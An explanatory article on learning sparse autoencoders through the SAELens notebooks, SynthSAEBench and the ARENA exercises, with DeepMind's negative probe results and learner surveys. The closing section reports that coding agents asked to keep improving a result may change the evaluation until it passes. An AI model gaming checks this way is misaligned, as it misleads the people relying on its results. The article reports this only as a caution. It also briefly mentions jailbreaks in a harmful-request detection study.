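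The first exercise is much easier than anything in a language model because the features can all be at right angles and the SAE has exactly one latent for each. The learner can then make it harder by putting 32 features into 16 dimensions, which forces superposition, or by making some features tend to occur together. In another variation, one feature can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". If a feature, its parent and its grandparent each have a 50% chance of being active before this rule applies, the feature ends up active 12.5% of the time. Learners may see absorption in this variation, and they can confirm it against the true features.

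### SynthSAEBench

The fifth notebook uses the same idea on a scale closer to a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) designed *SynthSAEBench* as a standard test for SAE architectures, because earlier synthetic experiments were small and each paper had built its own. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. A few features are common and most are rare. 128 trees contain 10,880 of the features, and a feature in a tree can be active only when its parent is active and its siblings are not. Superposition is high, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour.

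The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. SAELens' *SynthSAEBench* page gives these results for SAEs with 25 active latents, averaged over several training runs:

| Architecture | F1 | MCC | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.879 | 0.793 | 77.9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.732 | 0.753 | 79.5% |
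| BatchTopK | 0.732 | 0.757 | 79.2% |
| Standard L1 | 0.556 | 0.604 | 76.5% |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.446 | 0.693 | 83.5% |

F1 measures whether a latent fires at the right times. It is low if the latent often fires without its feature or often fails to fire when the feature is present. Matching Pursuit chooses latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It has the best reconstructions and the worst F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the superposition, its reconstructions improved further while its F1 and MCC fell. They conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features. This gives a learner who has just finished the third notebook a good reason not to choose an SAE by explained variance alone.

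Matryoshka's lead depends partly on the number of active latents. With 20 instead of 25, JumpReLU reaches an F1 of 0.824 and Matryoshka 0.860, so most of the gap disappears.

Logistic regression probes, simple classifiers that each learn one feature from labelled examples, had an average F1 of 0.974, and no SAE came close. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAE failures can't all be due to language models having features that aren't directions, because here every feature is a direction and the SAEs still fall short. They accept the objection that 4,096 latents can't cover 16,384 features and that the training loss rewards latents for mixing in features that have no latent of their own, but they treat this as the problem to solve, since SAEs on real models face it too. The result is strong evidence that current training methods are flawed, but it can't show whether the features of real models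 are directions. A perfect score also wouldn't guarantee success on a language model, because the number of features and the links between them are guesses.

A high F1 doesn't imply a high MCC. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a researcher ran Anthropic's Claude in a loop to look for better SAE designs. A commenter was impressed by the F1 scores but puzzled that the MCC was still well below 1. The two can differ because when a latent fires depends on the encoder, while what it adds depends on the decoder, so a latent can fire at the right times even if its direction contains parts of other features.

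Researchers have also used the benchmark to test other benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) trained 35 SAEs on it, then added three deliberately broken SAEs and a perfect one built from the true features. A reliable measure should rank the perfect SAE first and the broken ones last.

### What version 6 changed

SAELens released version 6 in 2025, and much of the older teaching code dates from before it. The most visible change is to loading. `SAE.from_pretrained` used to return three values: the SAE, its settings and a record of how often each latent fires. It now returns only the SAE:

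| Version | Loading call |
|---|---|
| Before version 6 | `sae, cfg_dict, sparsity = SAE.from_pretrained(...)` |
| Version 6 | `sae = SAE.from_pretrained(...)` |

According to the SAELens migration guide, the old form should still work and only gives a deprecation warning. But on an older version, the new form puts all three values into `sae`, so the next call to `sae.encode` fails.

Learners will keep seeing the old three-value form because Hugging Face, the website that hosts most SAEs, prints it in an automatic instruction box on its SAELens model pages. The box has placeholders for the release and SAE names, so its code can't run as written. On the page for the OLMo SAEs, the box has three values, but the author's own example has one. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's example for the Gemma 3 4B SAEs still used three. That example also calls the release `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`,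 while the SAELens guide uses `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`. If loading fails, the learner should check the names against the SAELens list before looking at the number of values.

Old training code is more likely to break. Version 6 moved the SAE's own settings into a separate section, with a different class for each architecture, and removed many options. Two of the removed options were among the three changes that Bloom said in 2024 had made training faster. One was ghost gradients, an extra loss term meant to revive dead latents. Soon after publication, someone pointed out a bug in Bloom's implementation, although the SAEs were still quite good. The other option started the decoder bias at a central point of the activations. SAELens now always starts it at zero.

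SAELens' own teaching material has also needed correction. Version 6 stores information about the model an SAE came from under `cfg.metadata`, including whether to put a special start token before each text. The official notebooks read that setting from the wrong place until October 2025, when SAELens' *Releases* (2025) recorded the fix. The training page still gives two different commands for starting a run from the command line, one of which predates version 6.

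### What runs on free hardware

Colab's free tier has usually offered a GPU with about 16 GB of memory, though Google doesn't guarantee one. GPT-2 Small fits easily, and one of Bloom's SAEs takes up only about 150 MB, so the first two notebooks can run on it. Gemma 2 2B needs about 10 GB at full precision, which leaves less room for long texts or several SAEs at once.

The small story model can also run on a free processor, but a full training run may take longer than the session allows. Learners can shorten the run and still see the measures change. Training on a larger model takes longer. Bloom's team trained a GPT-2 Small SAE on 300 million tokens in three hours. That would cost around $1.50 at the price Bloom gave for an earlier run, about $10 for 20 hours on a rented A6000. According to SAELens, training a decent SAE for a real language model takes a matter of hours on a single A100,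 a more powerful processor.

The small synthetic exercises don't need a GPU. A full SynthSAEBench run uses 200 million samples and takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100, a GPU far faster than any in the free tier. A learner can use fewer samples, but the scores won't be comparable with the published ones. SAELens's trained benchmark SAEs are also on Hugging Face, so a learner can download one and compare its latents with the true features without training anything.

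## The ARENA exercises on sparse autoencoders

In ARENA's exercises, the learner writes the important parts of the code, whereas the SAELens notebooks come with their code already written. Each ARENA notebook explains an idea and then gives a function with a description of its inputs and outputs but no body. The learner fills in the body and runs a test to check it. Anyone who gets stuck can read a hint or open a second notebook with the full solution.

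In an exercise on encoding, a learner might write a function that turns activations of shape (128, 768) into latent activations of shape (128, 24576). If they forget to subtract the decoder bias, the output still has the right shape, but its values are wrong and the test fails.

### Recovering features from a toy model

The earliest SAE exercises use a toy model from Anthropic that compresses five features into two numbers, h = Wx, and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). If the features are rare enough, training usually spaces their directions 72° apart, like the corners of a pentagon.

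When the feature directions have length one, a reading along one feature's direction picks up 0.31 of a neighbouring feature, and a bias of −0.31 cancels this. But when two features are active at once and their directions are 144° apart, they add up to a vector of length 0.62 along the direction of the third feature between them, so the pair looks like a weak version of that feature. The arrangement works only because such pairs are rare.

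The learner trains an SAE with five latents on the two numbers and checks whether it finds the five directions. Often a latent dies early, meaning that it stops firing. It then has no effect on the loss, so training can't improve it. Resampling fixes this by periodically finding dead latents and pointing each one at an input that the SAE reconstructs badly. If the SAE has found only four of the five directions, it can still produce the fifth by firing both neighbours at 1.62. But this more than triples the sparsity penalty, so the loss is lower with a weaker, less accurate reconstruction. Inputs with the missing feature therefore have high reconstruction error, and resampling tends to pick them. The exercises in McDougall's *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* (2023) end with resampling recovering every feature the toy model had learned.

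An SAE can have a low reconstruction error and still fail to recover the features. For example, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild any pair of numbers exactly, but they match at most one of the five features. In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) describes studying the course alone and promises a later article about an SAE that has a reconstruction loss of 0.0000 but still isn't readable.

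### Rebuilding a dashboard

The exercises on real models start by using SAELens and Neuronpedia together, so the learner can look up on Neuronpedia any latent that fires in the notebook. arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models*, an unofficial study guide, suggests looking for one latent that seems to be about meaning, one about grammar and one that the learner can't explain.

The learner then rebuilds the dashboard's panels in code. To find the top-activating texts, the code can run a few thousand passages through the model, save one latent's activation on every token, and pick the largest values. If it stores the activations as one long list, it has to convert each position back into a passage and a token. With 128 tokens per passage, position 1,000 is token 104 of passage 7, counting from zero, because 7 × 128 + 104 = 1,000. The code then prints each top token with its neighbours. It also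 uses the saved activations to plot the histogram and to calculate the density, which is the share of activations above zero.

A learner who has the code can avoid the biases of Neuronpedia's top examples by randomly sampling examples from the weaker activations or by using software manuals instead of web pages.

The learner also writes code for automatic interpretation, which raises the question of how to score a whole SAE's descriptions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind team that included McDougall, recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. If an SAE has 99 perfectly explained latents that each fire on one token in 10,000, and one meaningless latent that fires on half of all tokens, the plain average score is 0.99 and the weighted average is 0.02. The weighted average is closer to what a learner would find by typing in a sentence and looking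 at which latents fire.

### A worked example: who gets the milk?

In the other large block of exercises on single SAEs, students find the latents that matter for a particular task, indirect object identification. For example, GPT-2 Small should complete "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave some milk to" with "Mary".

Researchers had already traced this behaviour to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others pass this to the last token, where a final group attends less to "John" and copies "Mary". The heads that detect the repetition also send a signal about position, but nobody knew exactly what it represented.

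Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, answered this with SAEs trained on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. They measured each latent's contribution to the answer as follows:

1. Run the prompt and subtract John's logit from Mary's. This is the logit difference.
2. Write the layer's attention output as a sum of latents, a bias and the SAE's error.
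3. Set one latent to zero, keep everything else, and run the remaining layers.
4. Subtract the new logit difference from the old one.

Here is the calculation with made-up logits:

| Run | Mary | John | Logit difference | Latent's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 14.0 | 10.5 | 3.5 | |
| Latent A set to zero | 13.2 | 11.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Latent B set to zero | 13.0 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
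| Latent C set to zero | 14.2 | 10.2 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

At first, the model assigns "Mary" about 33 times the probability of "John". Without latent A, the ratio falls to about 7. Latent B raises the scores of both names equally, so it may matter for predicting a name but not for choosing between them. Latent C works against the right answer.

A quicker method applies the logit lens to the latent's direction and multiplies the result by the latent's activation. It works only for latents on the last token, because the model computes its prediction from that token's vector. A latent that fires on the second "John" can affect the prediction only through later heads that carry its information to the last token, so the learner has to rerun the model to see its effect. Ablating one latent at a time can also miss effects, because if two latents carry the same information, removing either one may change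 nothing.

Three latents in layer 5 made a notable difference. Kissane and colleagues looked at the latents' dashboards, which Johnny Lin had added to Neuronpedia, and saw that all three fired on repeated words that had earlier come just before or after "and". This suggested that the unexplained signal was whether the repeated name had come before or after "and".

They then tested the idea without using SAEs. They took the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" and replaced them with outputs from altered prompts. One set of prompts had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Outputs from these prompts preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. If the model had relied only on which name came first, the second change should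 have had little effect.

### Gradients, transcoders and attribution graphs

Ablation shows that a latent affects the answer but not what activated the latent. The circuit exercises therefore begin with gradients between latents. A gradient measures how much a later latent's activation changes relative to a small change in an earlier latent's activation. If the earlier latent has an activation of 2 and the gradient is 0.3, it accounts for roughly 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of the later activation.

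That estimate applies to one input. There may be an MLP between the two latents, and its neurons switch on and off depending on the text, so the gradient can be quite different in another sentence. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that helps activate a later latent. One sentence isn't enough to tell whether English surnames would also help activate the later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

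Transcoders make this easier. An SAE reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Each transcoder latent reads from the residual stream through its encoder row and writes to it through its decoder column. The direct connection between two latents on the same token is the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder column and the later latent's encoder row. If these are (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.5, 1), the dot product is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5. Ignoring normalisation, an activation of 2 in the earlier latent then adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the later latent's input, whatever the text.

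An attribution graph combines many such connections for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the output, and its edges show how much each node contributed to the next. Learners first build one from scratch, writing the code that computes the gradients between nodes and then the code that prunes the graph to a readable size. They then use circuit-tracer, an open-source library that automates these steps and connects to Neuronpedia. The library also lets them group related latents into "supernodes" and run experiments on them.

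A graph describes the model with its MLPs replaced, and that model may not behave like the original. When Anthropic's researchers replaced a model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, a variant whose latents can write to several later layers, the outputs matched the original model's in only about half of cases. The experiments in the second half of the exercises are therefore needed to check whether a graph describes the original model.

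### Training case studies

In the training exercises, learners use SAELens to train sparse autoencoders on four sets of activations: the MLP output of the small story model from the SAELens notebook, the attention output of a two-layer model without MLPs, the residual stream of Gemma 2B, and an MLP layer of OthelloGPT. OthelloGPT, which predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, is a useful test because learners can work out the board position from the moves and compare it with the latents. arena-in-12-weeks treats training as optional because it adds a lot of data handling that learners don't need for the main ideas.

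### How the exercises changed

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | McDougall has seven sets ready for ARENA 3.0, the course's third run. Five are about superposition and two about SAEs. |
| October 2024 | An expansion leaves two sets, 1.3.1 on superposition and a much larger 1.3.2 on SAEs. |
| February 2026 | McDougall announces the split of the SAE set into 1.3.3, on single SAEs, and 1.4.2, on circuits. |
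| August 2026 | Kaieda's list of the course has the toy-model material as 1.5.4, "Superposition & SAEs". |

ARENA has reused its old exercise numbers. In Kaieda's list, 1.3.1 is about linear probes and 1.3.2 is about steering, so someone following a 2024 recommendation to "do 1.3.2" will open the wrong exercises.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025) said in a footnote that ARENA would switch to the new SAEs for Gemma 3. No public source confirms that this has happened. McDougall's February 2026 announcement doesn't mention it, and in July the unofficial guide arena-in-12-weeks still listed the original Gemma Scope as the collection used in the Gemma exercises. That guide could be out of date, so it's safer for learners to check which release the notebook loads.

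### Google DeepMind's negative results

Between the 2024 expansion and the 2026 reorganisation, McDougall's own team lost some of its enthusiasm for SAEs. Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs could do a practical task better than simpler methods. The task they chose was detecting harmful requests from users, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply.

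The team trained classifiers on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for a harder test with different datasets and jailbreaks. They compared dense linear probes, which used all the activations, with SAE probes, which used between one and 50 SAE latents. The team expected the SAE probes to do better on the harder test, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training data.

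Instead, dense probes were nearly perfect even on the harder test. Single latents did worse, and probes with five or more latents came close but usually fell short. Those SAE probes had been nearly perfect on data like their training set, so they did worse here because they generalised poorly. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations helped but didn't close the gap.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other differences between the sets before the comparison, which probably helped the dense probes too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without SAEs could also detect such flaws.

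Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research lower priority, citing this result and other teams' failures in steering, probing and unlearning. They still considered SAEs useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and wanted more work on the method's basic flaws.

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment didn't test SAEs' main promise. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a dense probe, because classifiers built from a few concepts don't necessarily generalise better. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and others had earlier used this approach to remove gender information from a classifier of people's professions, without any data labelled by gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well on that task,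 which makes the result less impressive.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large gap was still a bad sign, since it suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. Another commenter suggested that the SAE might have found the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the benchmark's. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would test this better.

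The objections weaken the case against using SAEs to find out what a model represents, but they don't make SAEs good classifiers. Learners can now compare SAEs with linear probes themselves, because the 2026 course places exercises on probes before those on SAEs. McDougall said the SAE set was split because it had become very long, and didn't attribute the reorganisation to the negative results.

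### What is known about learners

ARENA surveyed the 27 participants in its sixth run, and ARENA surveyed the 29 in its seventh. All ratings are averages out of 10:

| | ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | ARENA 7.0, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in interpretability, before and after | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits, before and after | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 |
| Enjoyment of the whole programme | 8.9 | 9.7 |
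| Estimated time to learn the interpretability week alone | 3.5 weeks | 3.2 weeks |

Interpretability was the favourite part of the course for 15 of the 29 participants in ARENA 7.0. At the end of the course, four of the 29 were in hiring processes for technical AI safety jobs, one as a direct result of attending. After ARENA 6.0, four participants had confirmed offers to start or continue full-time work in the field.

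These figures are weak evidence of what participants learn from the SAE exercises, and no published study measures this. Participants rated themselves, there was no comparison group, and the seventh run had about 370 applicants for 30 places. The interpretability week covers much more than SAEs, and participants can choose between notebooks, so some may not have done the SAE exercises. Both runs also took place before the 2026 reorganisation.

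People studying ARENA's material alone probably find it harder to finish. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes TARA, a part-time course that uses this material. The 19 participants who responded estimated, on average, a 41.8% chance of completing the curriculum on their own.

In an August 2026 account, Kaieda reports that a manual installation left out sae-lens and sae-vis, two packages needed for 1.3.3, although both were on ARENA's list of requirements. Kaieda recommends using ARENA's installation script and checking that the packages load before starting. The toy-model exercises ran quickly on an ordinary processor. For 1.3.3, which Kaieda hadn't started, the advice to people short of memory was to skip the Gemma parts, stick to GPT-2 or rent a GPU. Most of Kaieda's difficulties came from keeping track of array shapes rather than the mathematics.

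### Exercises in the age of coding assistants

ARENA used to advise learners not to use coding assistants, so that they would work through details such as the matrix multiplications in attention themselves. In February 2026, McDougall leaned towards recommending that more people use language models to move faster and do only the exercises that seem worthwhile. The new course website has a built-in assistant.

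McDougall argues that the exercises are still useful even though an assistant can turn a paper into working code, partly because someone has already tested the notebooks and learners won't waste time on outdated libraries. Kaieda's missing packages show that this doesn't always hold for local installations. McDougall also argues that the exercises introduce ideas in a sensible order and explain how they relate to the rest of the field.

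McDougall's strongest argument concerns experiments that go wrong. Coding agents write good first drafts, but when asked to keep improving a result, they may change the evaluation until the result passes. Some ARENA exercises instead have learners investigate failures. In one from the set on emergent misalignment, learners work out why a steering experiment failed.

An assistant can also defeat the purpose of an exercise, because the tests check the code, not who wrote it. Someone who only asks the assistant to fill in the missing functions could pass every test without learning how an SAE works. Kaieda worked through the course with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asking it why a solution was correct and using it to set up further experiments.
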